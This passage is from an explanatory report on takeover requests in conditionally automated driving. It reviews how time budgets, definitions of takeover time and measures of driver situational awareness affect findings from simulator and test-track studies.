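# Takeover requests in conditionally automated driving: how time budgets and head-up or head-down displays affect driver situational awareness

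## What a takeover request is and how a takeover is measured

A takeover request is a signal that the driver of a self-driving car must resume driving. It belongs to conditional automation (Level 3), in which the car does all the driving under set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. Meanwhile, the driver may type, read or watch a video but must respond to the request. Designers must decide how much time the request gives and whether its visual part appears near the driver's view of the road or on a screen below it. Researchers have tested both choices many times since about 2010, largely in driving simulators. They have not all measured the same thing, so two studies that report a "takeover time" may have timed different events.

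### Why a Level 3 car hands back control

The level numbers come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into six levels by how driving is divided between the human and the system. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and correct the system's errors, with or without a warning. At Level 3, the system also watches the road, and the human becomes the fallback, who need not supervise but must be able to drive when the system cannot continue. At Level 4, the system provides its own fallback, if necessary by stopping the car safely, and the person in the driver's seat is a passenger. A level describes a feature while it is running, so the same car can drive at Level 3 in a traffic jam and at Level 0 ten minutes later.

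A Level 3 driver must be "receptive", which means noticing takeover requests and evident failures, such as a tyre blowing out. SAE International compares this to noticing that a telephone is ringing, which a person can do without monitoring it. The driver does not have to know what the traffic is doing before the request. A Level 2 driver who does the job properly already knows where the surrounding cars are when taking over, but a Level 3 driver who also follows the rules may have to work this out in the seconds that the request allows.

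Some requests come because the car is about to leave the conditions the feature was designed for, such as when a traffic jam clears, the motorway ends, or the lane markings stay unreadable for too long. Others follow a failure, such as a faulty radar sensor, or an event the system cannot handle, such as a crash scene. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* separates predictable situations from unpredictable ones. This difference affects how much warning the car can give. A car with a map can announce a motorway exit minutes ahead. For a crash scene behind a bend, the range of the sensors limits the warning time, and the only design decision that can extend it is to have the car drive more slowly.

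SAE International expects a Level 3 system to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request, but gives no exact figure. If the driver does nothing, the car may carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as stopping in its lane. The SAE definition of Level 3 does not guarantee that manoeuvre in every situation, although the laws for cars on sale set their own requirements.

### One takeover, step by step

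If a car travelling at 100 km/h detects a broken-down vehicle in its lane and issues a takeover request, a driver who is typing on a tablet first has to notice the request. Requests can combine a sound or seat vibration with a visual warning on a head-down or head-up display. A head-down display is a screen on the dashboard or centre console, which the driver must look down or aside to read. A head-up display shows information in the driver's forward view, on or through the windscreen. However, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Your Interface, Your Control* that a driver absorbed in a phone may not respond to a warning on the windscreen.

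Next the driver puts the task down, which can take longer than expected. *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020), a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), lists some of the delays: finding a secure place for the tablet, taking off reading glasses, and sitting up from a reclined seat. Some drivers also want to finish what they are doing first, such as writing an email.

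The driver then looks at the road, puts their hands on the wheel and moves their feet to the pedals. These movements are almost reflexive, but understanding the traffic takes longer. The driver has to see the broken-down vehicle, find out whether the next lane is free and judge how fast the car in the mirror is approaching. The driver then makes the first deliberate input, by turning the wheel or pressing the brake, and some time later is driving stably, with the car settled in a lane and the obstacle behind it.

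Real takeovers are less orderly than this. A driver may put a hand on the wheel while still looking at the tablet, or swerve before knowing what is in the next lane. A fast response therefore does not prove that the driver understood the traffic, and neither a fast response nor an understanding of the traffic guarantees good driving afterwards.

The time budget is the time between the request and the point where the automation stops or the car reaches the hazard. Takeover time runs from the request until the driver resumes control. The time left is the budget minus the takeover time. At 100 km/h a car travels 27.8 m per second, so it covers 222 m in a budget of 8 seconds. A driver who takes over after 2.7 seconds has used 75 m and has 5.3 seconds and 147 m left. Steady braking at about 2.6 m/s² from that point would stop the car just short of the hazard, and ordinary brakes can slow a car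 much harder than that.

With a budget of 4 seconds, the same driver has 1.3 seconds and 36 m left, and stopping in that distance would take 10.7 m/s², more than most tyres can deliver even on dry asphalt. Halving the budget removes three quarters of the time left. In practice the driver would probably hurry. Tanshi and Söffker (2024), in *A quantitative model of takeover request time budget for conditionally automated driving*, summarise earlier studies as finding that shorter budgets produce shorter takeover times and poorer driving. The car may also slow down during the request, which would give the driver some extra time that this calculation leaves out.

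The event that ends the time budget can also vary, so it needs checking in each study. It may be a collision or the end of the automation, and *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) combines the time to a collision and the time to other boundaries in one variable. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* subtracts a minimum safety distance before dividing by speed. With a margin of 20 m, the 8 seconds in the example would become 7.3.

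### Where the clock stops

Studies nearly always measure takeover time from the request, but they disagree about when it ends. Most Level 2 data has no request to measure from because drivers step in unprompted, so *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) measures from the logged moment of disengagement instead.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, starts from the ISO 21959 definition of takeover time as the interval from the request until the start of manual driving. Liang and colleagues found that researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some use the first visible sign that the driver is physically back at the controls, such as a hand on the wheel or a button press. Others use the first deliberate steering or braking, which they usually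 detect when the wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10% of its travel. Liang and colleagues chose deliberate input, partly because the time drivers need to get their hands back on the wheel hardly changes between situations. The time budget they propose, which is a predicted takeover time plus a takeover buffer, depends on that choice.

Many experimenters use a button press to measure takeover because it gives an exact time, although a driver can press a button without having looked up. Drivers in Gomaa and colleagues' simulator pressed a red button on the steering wheel with the thumb, while those in *DeepTake* (2020) had to press two buttons at once. *ViE-Take* justifies the method by noting that the moment when a driver's attention returns to the road is hard to capture.

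Studies that measure takeover by the driver's actual steering or braking use different thresholds. In *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026), reaction time ends when the driver first moves the wheel or presses the brake, but takeover time ends only when the steering angle has changed by 2 degrees. A driver who brakes hard and steers afterwards would have a short reaction time and a long takeover time. The neuro-fuzzy paper uses a threshold of 2.0 newton metres of steering torque or 5% of brake travel, and includes in the total the time the car then takes to become stable. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* instead defines "takeover time" as the time left between the driver's takeover and the collision.

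*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports that drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react by pressing a button. The same drivers took another 3.89 seconds on average to regain control of the car, with individual values from 0.05 to 21.20 seconds. In the example with the 8-second budget, a driver with these mean times would have 4.9 seconds and 136 m left when pressing the button, and 1.0 second and 28 m left after regaining control. None of the experiment's three factors, which included visibility, had a significant effect on reaction time. This fits the view that getting back to the controls is mostly reflex. An experimenter who measures only reaction time may therefore miss an effect that appears later in the takeover.

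A second problem with averages across studies is that they hide slow drivers. Liang and colleagues cite a frequently used average of 2.72 seconds, based on some 520 cases from the literature. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* draws on a meta-analysis of 129 studies and keeps only those that calculated takeover time in the same way, which makes the times comparable. But each of its 519 data points is the mean of a whole experimental condition, so it doesn't show how long the slowest individuals took. Even the means that Liang and colleagues cite range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton that involved no emergency, individual drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* nevertheless describes 2.72 seconds as the minimum generally thought necessary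 to regain control safely, although the figure is a mean, many drivers need longer, and it does not measure safety.

Liang and colleagues warn that takeover times can also differ substantially between real cars and simulators. Four vehicle manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers, which took 1.14 seconds on average, less than half the figure from the literature. Cao, Zhou and colleagues conclude in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* that the lack of standard measures makes the findings hard to consolidate. A half-second difference between two experiments may come entirely from how they define takeover time, so the safest comparison is between conditions within one experiment, where every takeover is timed the same way.

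### Measuring situational awareness

ISO defines situational awareness by three levels: perceiving what is in the surroundings, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In the example, the driver perceives a car in the left mirror, comprehends that it is gaining, and projects that it will be alongside in three seconds, just when a lane change would begin. A driver who reaches only the first level may still steer into the car.

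The most direct way to measure drivers' situational awareness is to ask them about the scene. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the driver cannot foresee, hides the scene and asks what was in it. The questions can cover all three levels of awareness, such as where the red car was, whether it was gaining, and whether the gap would have been large enough. *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness* (2022) describes the technique as highly reliable and valid, and adds that drivers cannot prepare for the questions. But SAGAT measures awareness only at the moment of the freeze, and awareness changes by the second during a takeover. The answers also depend on memory, so a driver who used a piece of information and then forgot it scores as unaware. Finally,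 a freeze in the middle of a takeover interrupts the manoeuvre, whose quality the experimenter may also want to measure.

Questionnaires given after the drive avoid interrupting it. *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) describes one, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, which combines ratings of how much attention the situation demanded, how much the driver could supply, and how well the driver understood the situation. But people cannot report what they never noticed, so a driver who missed a car in the mirror may well rate their awareness highly.

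Eye tracking does not require pausing the drive or asking for an opinion, and *Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time* (2021) recommends it because it runs continuously without disturbing the driver. The simplest version records whether, how soon and for how long the driver looked at a hazard, such as a broken-down vehicle. At best, this approximates the first level of awareness, because people can look at an object without registering it, or notice a large moving object from the corner of the eye without looking straight at it. *Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism* (2021) tries to predict SAGAT answers from gaze, but treats gaze position alone as insufficient. The object's visibility also matters, since a pedestrian in white is easier to detect than one in dark clothes.

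Counting looks at mirrors and signs shows how often a driver checks the wider surroundings, which a count of looks at one hazard misses. A driver who checks both mirrors before steering has at least collected the information for a safe lane change. But a mirror check can be pure habit, and the right number of checks depends on the road, so a low count on an empty carriageway with no signs isn't evidence of poor awareness.

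Gaze entropy, finally, describes how the looks are spread. *Quantitative Evaluation of driver's situation awareness in virtual driving through Eye tracking* (2024) discusses two forms. For stationary gaze entropy, the researcher divides the scene into areas, finds the share pᵢ of looks that falls on each, and computes

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

If a driver divides the looks equally among the road ahead, two mirrors and the dashboard, the result is 2 bits. If 85% go to the road and 5% to each of the other three, it is 0.85 bits. Gaze transition entropy measures how unpredictable the next look is, given the present one:

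H = −Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ,

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that a look at area i leads to a look at area j. A driver who circles through the four areas in a fixed order scores 2 bits on the stationary form and zero on this one.

Neither formula accounts for which parts of the scene matter. A driver who looks equally often at the road, the tablet, a passenger and a field also scores 2 bits, while one who keeps watching the broken-down vehicle and knows exactly where it is scores close to zero. A rise in entropy after a request is therefore a reason to check what the driver looked at, but on its own it is weak evidence of understanding.

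Some researchers infer awareness from the takeover itself, reasoning that a driver who took over well must have understood the traffic. This is circular for the questions in this report, because if awareness and performance both come from the same steering trace, no experiment can show that one improved without the other. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) uses a sounder method, measuring awareness with both questionnaires and eye movements and recording performance separately.

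### Measuring workload and takeover quality

Mental workload is the mental effort that a task demands. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which drivers rate six things, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. It is inexpensive and well tested, but drivers fill it in afterwards, so their ratings may combine the few seconds of the takeover with the minutes of typing before it. A low score is not always good, since ISO notes that having too little to do can make drivers drowsy.

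Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, so it can track changes in workload as they happen. As tasks get harder, activity in the theta frequency band tends to rise at the front of the head, while activity in the alpha band tends to fall farther back on the head. Researchers use the ratio of the two as an index of workload. Gomaa and colleagues cite an experiment in which this index rose with the number of aeroplanes that players of a landing game had to guide at once. They also acknowledge that such physiological measures are extremely hard to replicate and depend heavily on interpretation, and they use the NASA-TLX to guide their interpretation of the EEG. Muscles also produce electrical signals, which can interfere with the recording when drivers grab the steering wheel.

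Takeover quality is how safely and smoothly the driver handles the car after the request. *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving* (2020) lists the common measures: speed, acceleration, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), time or distance to collision, steering and pedal movements, deviation from the lane, and crashes. Each measure has limits. Maximum resulting acceleration, the largest combined value of braking and sideways acceleration, identifies abrupt manoeuvres. However, an abrupt manoeuvre may be correct with 36 m left, and a driver who does nothing shows little acceleration before hitting the obstacle. Minimum time to collision would identify that driver, but it can't be used when the request concerns a motorway exit and there is nothing to hit. Lane deviation rises in any lane change, however well the driver performs it, so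 Tanshi and Söffker advise measuring it over the whole manoeuvre and judging each scenario separately.

Some researchers have responded to this by combining the measures into a single score. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) names three such composites, the Takeover Controllability Rating, the Takeover Performance Score and the Takeover Performance Index. A composite can show that one design led to better takeovers than another. It is less useful for choosing between giving drivers two more seconds and placing the warning better, because drivers who react sooner but steer worse can score the same as drivers who react later but steer better.

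## The first simulator tests of how fast drivers take back control

In 2013, Gold, Damböck and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich and BMW tested how far ahead of a hazard a car must alert a driver who has stopped watching the road. In *Take over!*, they gave one group of drivers 5 seconds of warning and another group 7. Later experimenters reused much of the design, including the crash scene and the thresholds for counting steering and braking as deliberate.

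### A crash ahead, with 5 or 7 seconds to go

Thirty-two BMW employees, with a mean age of just under 28, sat in a moving simulator while the car drove itself at 120 km/h in the right lane of a three-lane motorway. The experimenters told them that the automation was flawless and that they did not need to watch it unless it issued a request. During the drive, the drivers worked on a visually demanding task in bursts of 30 seconds, half of them on a handheld tablet and half on a screen in the centre console. A graph of their score encouraged them to concentrate on the task.

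After about 14 minutes, in the middle of a burst, the vehicle in front swerved into the middle lane and revealed crashed vehicles straight ahead. At the same moment, a tone sounded and an icon appeared in the instrument cluster. The crash was then 167 m away for the 5-second group and 233 m away for the 7-second group. Drivers could stop or move to the middle lane, which was free, but they had to check to know that.

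Seventeen other employees drove the same road manually for comparison, with no warning tone. Gold and colleagues excluded four drivers from the automated part of the experiment because the crash scene had caught their attention, and four from the manual part because of motion sickness and technical faults.

| | Automated, 5 s | Automated, 7 s | Manual, 5 s | Manual, 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers analysed | 15 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
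| Mean time to first deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s | – | – |
| Mean time to first deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s | – | – |
| Mean peak acceleration | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

The earlier steps of the takeover changed much less with the budget. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015), in *What determines the take-over time?*, cite times that Gold and Bengler published in 2014 for the same two budgets. Drivers first looked at the road after 0.7 seconds with the shorter budget and 0.9 seconds with the longer one, and their hands reached the wheel after 1.5 and 1.8 seconds.

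Drivers given 5 seconds to take over braked more often and made fewer mirror and shoulder checks than the other group. Three of them stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Many drivers in both groups used the side mirror and indicator when changing lanes, but only a minority looked over their shoulder. Gold and colleagues note that a car in the blind spot could have caused accidents in either group. They inferred drivers' situational awareness from such behaviour, whereas later experimenters questioned drivers about the traffic.

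Gold and colleagues concluded that drivers with less time react faster but generally worse. Their acceleration data only partly support this. The difference in peak acceleration between the two automated groups (6.81 versus 5.67 m/s²) was not statistically significant (p = 0.42), though groups of 15 and 13 are too small to rule out a moderate difference. At both time budgets, peak acceleration was two to three times as high after automation as in manual driving, and this difference was significant. Even the automated group with 7 seconds manoeuvred more violently than the manual group with 5. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that 7 seconds was too short for these distracted drivers than that it was safer than 5.

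### Why less time gives faster but rougher takeovers

Drivers who braked did so 1.04 seconds later when they had 7 seconds to take over instead of 5, which left them 0.96 seconds more for the manoeuvre. At 120 km/h, the average driver with 5 seconds had 98 m left when touching the brake and had to decelerate at 5.7 m/s² to stop in time. With 7 seconds, the average driver had 130 m left and could brake more gently, at 4.3 m/s².

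Drivers spent the extra second before braking mostly on looking and deciding, since they were only 0.3 seconds slower to put their hands on the wheel. Zeeb and colleagues argue that thinking, not movement, determines takeover time, because drivers can move their hands and feet while still working out the situation. They sorted 89 simulator drivers by how they had divided their gaze during automated driving. The group with the riskiest gaze pattern got back to the controls as fast as the others, but reacted late to an emergency and more often inappropriately.

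Gold and colleagues interpret the frequent braking as a way for drivers to gain time while they decide whether the next lane is free. This would explain why braking became rarer as the time budget grew. The manual drivers, who already knew the road scene, braked less than drivers taking over from automation with the same time budget.

Takeover time also depends on motivation. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, the meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) borrow a distinction from braking research between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they want to. A driver with time to spare may check the mirrors or adjust the seat before taking over, so a longer takeover time can be a sign of care.

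### Two, five and eight seconds at Stanford

Researchers at Stanford University tested a harsher handover, in which the car announced "Emergency, automation off" and returned control at once. The simulated car was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) towards a bend with roadworks. The lane markings had disappeared, and cones and an excavator closed the right lane. Drivers got control back 2, 5 or 8 seconds before the closure (40, 101 or 161 m at that speed).

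In the first version, 27 drivers had no task, and most watched the road. All nine drivers given 5 seconds and all nine given 8 stayed in the correct lane. Three of the nine given 2 seconds failed: one left the road, one entered the oncoming lanes and one hit the excavator. Steering was not significantly steadier with 8 seconds than with 5, but drivers given 8 seconds rated their comfort much higher, at 8.7 out of 10 compared with 5.2. Some of them were confused at first because they could not yet see why the car had given up control.

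In the second version, Mok, Ju and colleagues' *Emergency, Automation Off*, 30 drivers watched a video until the automation failed. Broadly as in the first version, most drivers coped when given 5 or 8 seconds, but few did when given 2. The summary of the first version also uses the word "few", although six of the nine drivers stayed in their lane, so we can infer little from the word about how much the video mattered. Watching a video also leaves the hands free, unlike using a tablet.

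These tests show that 2 seconds is too short, but nine drivers are too few to establish that 5 seconds is safe. Even if each driver had a 28% chance of failing, all nine would succeed about 5% of the time (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05), so the true failure rate could still be more than one in four.

### Takeovers without an emergency

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied the handovers that should be the most common, such as planned motorway exits. In their simulator, 26 drivers aged 20 to 52 either read a newspaper or monitored the automation at 70 mph (113 km/h). Takeover requests came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, with no hazard ahead.

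At that speed, a car travels 59 to 804 m during their takeover times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Drivers who were reading responded more slowly, and their times varied more. The frequent requests probably shortened these times, because drivers get faster with practice. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers were about 1 second faster on their second takeover than on their first, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate a request.

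In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, Stanton says that designers need to accommodate the full range of times rather than work from the mean or median. Response times usually have a long tail of slow values, which a lognormal curve describes well. If steering times in Gold and colleagues' 7-second group followed such a curve, with the reported mean of 3.65 seconds and standard deviation of 1.33, a budget equal to the mean would be too short for 43% of drivers. About 95% would start steering within 6.1 seconds, but about 2% would start after 7 seconds, when the car had already reached the crash ahead. This estimate extrapolates from at most 13 people, so it is weak evidence about real crash rates.

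Takeover times measured in emergencies do not apply to calm handovers, because drivers hurry when they can see a crash ahead. Eriksson warns that a lead time of 7 seconds, taken from studies of critical situations, could make an ordinary handover stressful and cause drivers to swerve or brake harshly. Such manoeuvres may be justified when they prevent a crash, but on an open motorway they endanger other road users. Times from calm handovers do not apply to emergencies either, since a driver who took 25 seconds to finish with a newspaper might have needed only 4 seconds with an obstacle in view.

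### How 7 seconds became the usual budget

The frequently used average takeover time of 2.72 seconds comes from the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which covers 4,556 participants. Mean times varied widely with the situation, from 0.87 seconds in an experiment where drivers had to brake for a salient red stop sign to 19.8 seconds in one where they saw a 60-second countdown. More than half of the means in the meta-analysis came from highly urgent situations, usually with a collision 8 seconds away or less. These averaged 2.25 seconds, compared with 3.95 seconds for situations of low urgency.

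Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study and found that a larger time budget lengthened the mean takeover time by 1.35 seconds. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton found a similar pattern across studies. For the most common budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds, mean takeover times were 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds respectively, or between 38% and 51% of the available time.

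Seven seconds gradually became the standard time budget. A 2015 review of eleven studies concluded that shorter budgets were insufficient for a fully distracted driver, although later reviews recommended other budgets. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time!*, report that most simulator studies had used a 7-second budget and issued the request just as the hazard appeared, as Gold and colleagues did. Using the same budget makes experiments easier to compare, and 7 seconds is more than twice the mean takeover time.

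The experiments do not establish a safe minimum time budget. Damböck and colleagues found in 2012 that drivers with 6 to 8 seconds drove no differently from manual drivers, but Gold and colleagues found large differences at 7 seconds. Zhang and colleagues say that their meta-analysis cannot support general guidelines on safe budgets. It covers the speed of takeovers but not their quality, and its mean times exclude drivers who never responded.

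### Driving after the takeover

The first touch of the brake is also a poor guide to when a driver is back in full control. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* combines two simulator experiments on city roads, in which speed and weaving settled within eight to ten seconds. Heart rate and skin conductance, which reflect stress and arousal, took longer. With a 7-second budget, a driver who takes over after 3 seconds would reach the hazard 4 seconds later, well before speed and weaving had settled.

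Other researchers have reported longer periods. Kim and colleagues asked drivers to say "stable" once they felt fully capable of driving, and the means in three experiments were 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds. Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers may need around 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 to stabilise the car completely. In another experiment, about a quarter of drivers spent more than 10 seconds of each minute outside their lane for over five minutes. These figures differ partly because the studies measured different things, from a feeling of readiness to lane keeping. All of them exceed 7 seconds, so even a driver who responds in time may need an easy stretch of road afterwards.

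### Test tracks and real roads

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Zhang and colleagues point out that drivers may respond more slowly in a simulator because they feel less at risk. Simulator studies may still show the direction of an effect correctly, they note, even when the response times are inaccurate.

Pipkorn and colleagues tested earlier requests on a track near Gothenburg. A hidden driver in the back seat controlled the car, so the 33 Volvo employees in the automated conditions believed it was driving itself. After 30 minutes of driving at up to 70 km/h, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary balloon car 3 seconds away. The takeover request had come 9 or 18 seconds before the balloon car, so most drivers had time to retake the controls before the hazard appeared. Another 15 employees drove with adaptive cruise control, which controls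 speed but not steering.

None of the drivers crashed. Drivers with 18 seconds began steering an average of 3.2 seconds before the balloon car, compared with 2.8 for those using cruise control and 2.5 for those with 9 seconds. Peak accelerations in the 9-second group were only 1.2 times those with cruise control, whereas Gold and colleagues found a two- to threefold increase. The balloon car had been briefly visible from the crest of a hill, and 12 of the 16 drivers with 18 seconds noticed it before the car ahead changed lanes, compared with only 6 of the 17 with 9 seconds. The longer budget thus gave drivers a better chance of seeing the hazard early, as well as more time to avoid it.

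Pipkorn and colleagues also say the early request encouraged precautionary braking. The speed data fit this, because only the 18-second group slowed down before the obstacle. But the braking counts in the results section suggest the opposite. Nine of the ten drivers who braked in the 9-second group did so before the hazard appeared, compared with two of seven in the 18-second group.

Doubling the time budget from 9 to 18 seconds increased the time drivers needed to switch off the automation only from 4.4 to 5.0 seconds, whereas a trend from earlier reviews predicts an increase of 2.4 seconds. The method of switching off probably explains much of the difference between the predicted and measured increases. In most simulator studies, drivers end the automation by steering or braking, and a driver who sees a distant obstacle has no reason to do either yet. On the test track, drivers had to hold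 down two buttons for 0.6 seconds, and could do so straight after the request.

Three drivers in the 18-second group took 10 seconds or more to take back control. Two had trouble with the buttons, and one had both feet up on the seat and was using a phone and a notebook. Pipkorn and colleagues think these three would probably have responded too late, or even crashed, with a 9-second budget. Random assignment put them in the group with more time, so the absence of crashes in the 9-second group is less reassuring.

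The track experiment differed from the 2013 experiment in speed, time budget and when the hazard appeared, and its drivers chose their own tasks, so it does not show that real cars produce better takeovers than simulators. Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of a longer time budget from the effect of requesting a takeover before the hazard is visible.

Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, compared the takeover times of simulator drivers who were monitoring the automation with those of Tesla Model S drivers on the road. The two distributions correlated strongly, which supports using simulators for this research. However, the times themselves could still differ, and neither group was absorbed in another task.

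Some effects seen in simulators also appear in real cars. In *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, 20 people drove in rush-hour traffic around San Francisco, and their takeovers became faster with experience. In test-track experiments, the US road safety agency NHTSA found that the most effective requests included a non-visual signal. In the meta-analysis, takeovers were about 1.4 seconds faster with a sound or vibration than with a visual request alone.

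Takeover times in seconds are harder to transfer to real cars. Liang and colleagues cite mean times for real fleets from four manufacturers, ranging almost fourfold from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Cars may also give far less warning than the simulators did. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports real-vehicle tests in which two cars drifting out of their lane issued a takeover request only about half a second before leaving it.

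## Experiments on how long drivers need to understand the traffic

A driver may have both hands on the wheel two seconds after a takeover request and still not know whether the next lane is free. Gold and colleagues only inferred what drivers knew from their behaviour, but later researchers tried to measure how long drivers take to learn what is around the car. Their estimates range from 3 seconds to more than 20, largely because they tested different kinds of knowledge.

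### Lanes first, speeds last

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), 34 people aged 20 to 31 from an engineering university watched animated clips of traffic instead of driving. The clips showed a three-lane motorway from a car in the middle lane travelling at about 100 km/h, with all three mirrors visible. Each participant watched 24 clips in random order, each lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. Each clip contained four or six other cars, which never changed lane or speed.

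After each clip, participants rebuilt its final moment by placing cars on a plan of the road. They also marked each car as slower than their own, equally fast or faster. A program then paired the placed cars with the real ones in whichever way gave the smallest total distance:

distance error = min Σ √(Δx² + Δy²),

where Δx and Δy are the sideways and lengthwise gaps within a pair. The speed error is the sum of |v_placed − v_real| over the same pairs, with v equal to −1 for a slower car, 0 for an equally fast one and +1 for a faster one. Marking a faster car as slower therefore costs two points.

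| What participants reproduced | Clip length after which more time brought no significant improvement |
|---|---|
| The lane of each car | 3 s |
| The number of cars | 7 s |
| The positions of the cars | 12 s |
| The relative speeds of the cars | None found; still improving from 12 to 20 s |

For each scene, half the participants saw a longer version and half saw a shorter one with the same ending. The longer version gave a smaller speed error in 23 of 24 scenes, so easier scenes do not explain the pattern. Eye tracking, which worked for 21 participants, suggests why people judge speeds last. In the first few seconds, they divided their looks about equally between the road ahead and the mirrors, and after about 7 seconds they looked mostly ahead. Lu and colleagues think that people first find the cars and only then track their movement, since they have to work out speed from how a scene changes.

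The time drivers need to judge other cars' speeds should depend on how fast the scene changes, and in these clips it changed slowly. The other cars' speeds differed from the participant's by at most 2.5 m/s (9 km/h), so even the fastest gained only 7.5 m in 3 seconds. In a 2020 follow-up, Lu, Happee and de Winter's *Take over! A video-clip study*, the difference was 20 km/h, which amounts to about 17 m in 3 seconds. In its clips without a hazard, the speed error fell between 1 and 3 seconds and then did not change significantly up to 9 seconds. The finding that speeds take "20 s or more" may therefore apply mainly to cars moving at nearly the same speed as the driver's own, which are also the least urgent to judge.

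Participants in the 2017 experiment were poor judges of their own awareness. Those who felt short of time did not place the cars significantly worse than the others. This is a problem for any design that lets drivers decide when they are ready. In the experiment's pilot, seven people pressed a key once they would have felt safe taking over, and they generally did so within 12 seconds.

### Deciding with a crash ahead

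The cars in the 2017 clips posed no danger, and participants had nothing to decide. A hazard might make drivers more aware of the scene by giving it meaning, or it might hold their gaze so that they miss everything else. Lu, Happee and de Winter tested this with 32 students aged 22 to 29, who watched clips of 1 to 20 seconds. In 16 of the 28 clips, none longer than 9 seconds, a stationary car blocked the lane ahead and was about 20 m away when the clip ended. Braking could no longer prevent a collision by then, but at least one neighbouring lane was free in most of these clips. Participants had 5 seconds to choose between evading left, evading right, braking only and not taking over, and then they rebuilt the scene.

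Hazards drew participants' gaze most in the shortest clips, which lasted 1 second. At the end of these clips, 10% of participants were looking in the rear-view mirror if there was a hazard, compared with 48% if there was none. Participants also placed the cars less accurately after 1-second clips with a hazard than after those without one. In longer clips, hazards did not significantly affect what participants recalled, although they rated the scenes with hazards as far more dangerous.

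With 3 to 9 seconds of viewing, participants made the right decision about 95% of the time when there was no need to act, but only 75–80% of the time when there was a hazard. Longer hazard clips did not lead to significantly better decisions. Lu, Happee and de Winter suggest that this was because the cars blocking an escape route became apparent only at the end of a clip. If so, the experiment cannot show whether extra time helps when that information is available from the start.

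Most of the wrong answers were cautious. Of the 110 given across all the hazard clips, 76 were to brake when a lane was free. In the clips where at least one neighbouring lane was blocked, only 16 of 376 answers would have steered the car into a blocked lane. Because accuracy was low, Lu, Happee and de Winter conclude that cars should make such decisions themselves where possible, for example with automatic emergency braking. That advice is reasonable, but a driver who brakes unnecessarily at least hits the obstacle more slowly, whereas one who swerves may hit another car, and both errors count equally in the accuracy score.

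Participants' decisions were only loosely connected to what they recalled. When the right-hand lane was blocked, they correctly chose the left 99 times, but they then placed a car close by on the right in only 52% of those cases. They may have registered the car without being able to say where it was, or they may have chosen the left out of overtaking habit. The habit explanation fits less well with the clips in which both lanes were free, where participants chose the right 59 times and the left 33 times.

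Participants who made better decisions were no better at counting or placing cars (correlations of 0.01 and −0.07 with the errors). They tended to make smaller speed errors (−0.43), but with 32 participants this correlation missed the strict significance threshold that Lu, Happee and de Winter had set. It is still relevant to choosing a time budget, because it suggests that knowledge of speed, which takes longest to acquire, may be the most useful.

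### Hazards that have not happened yet

Besides obvious hazards such as a stationary car in the lane, drivers have to notice latent hazards, which are situations that could turn dangerous although nothing has gone wrong yet. *An empirical exploration of the impact of transition of control* (Vlakveld, Vissers and colleagues, 2015), a report from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, gives two examples. A pedestrian on the pavement may run across the road to catch a bus on the other side, or a bus at a stop may hide passengers who have just got off and are about to cross in front of it. In the second example, the driver can't see the passengers and has to infer from the bus that someone may be about to cross. Spotting a latent hazard is therefore closer to comprehension and projection than placing cars on a plan is.

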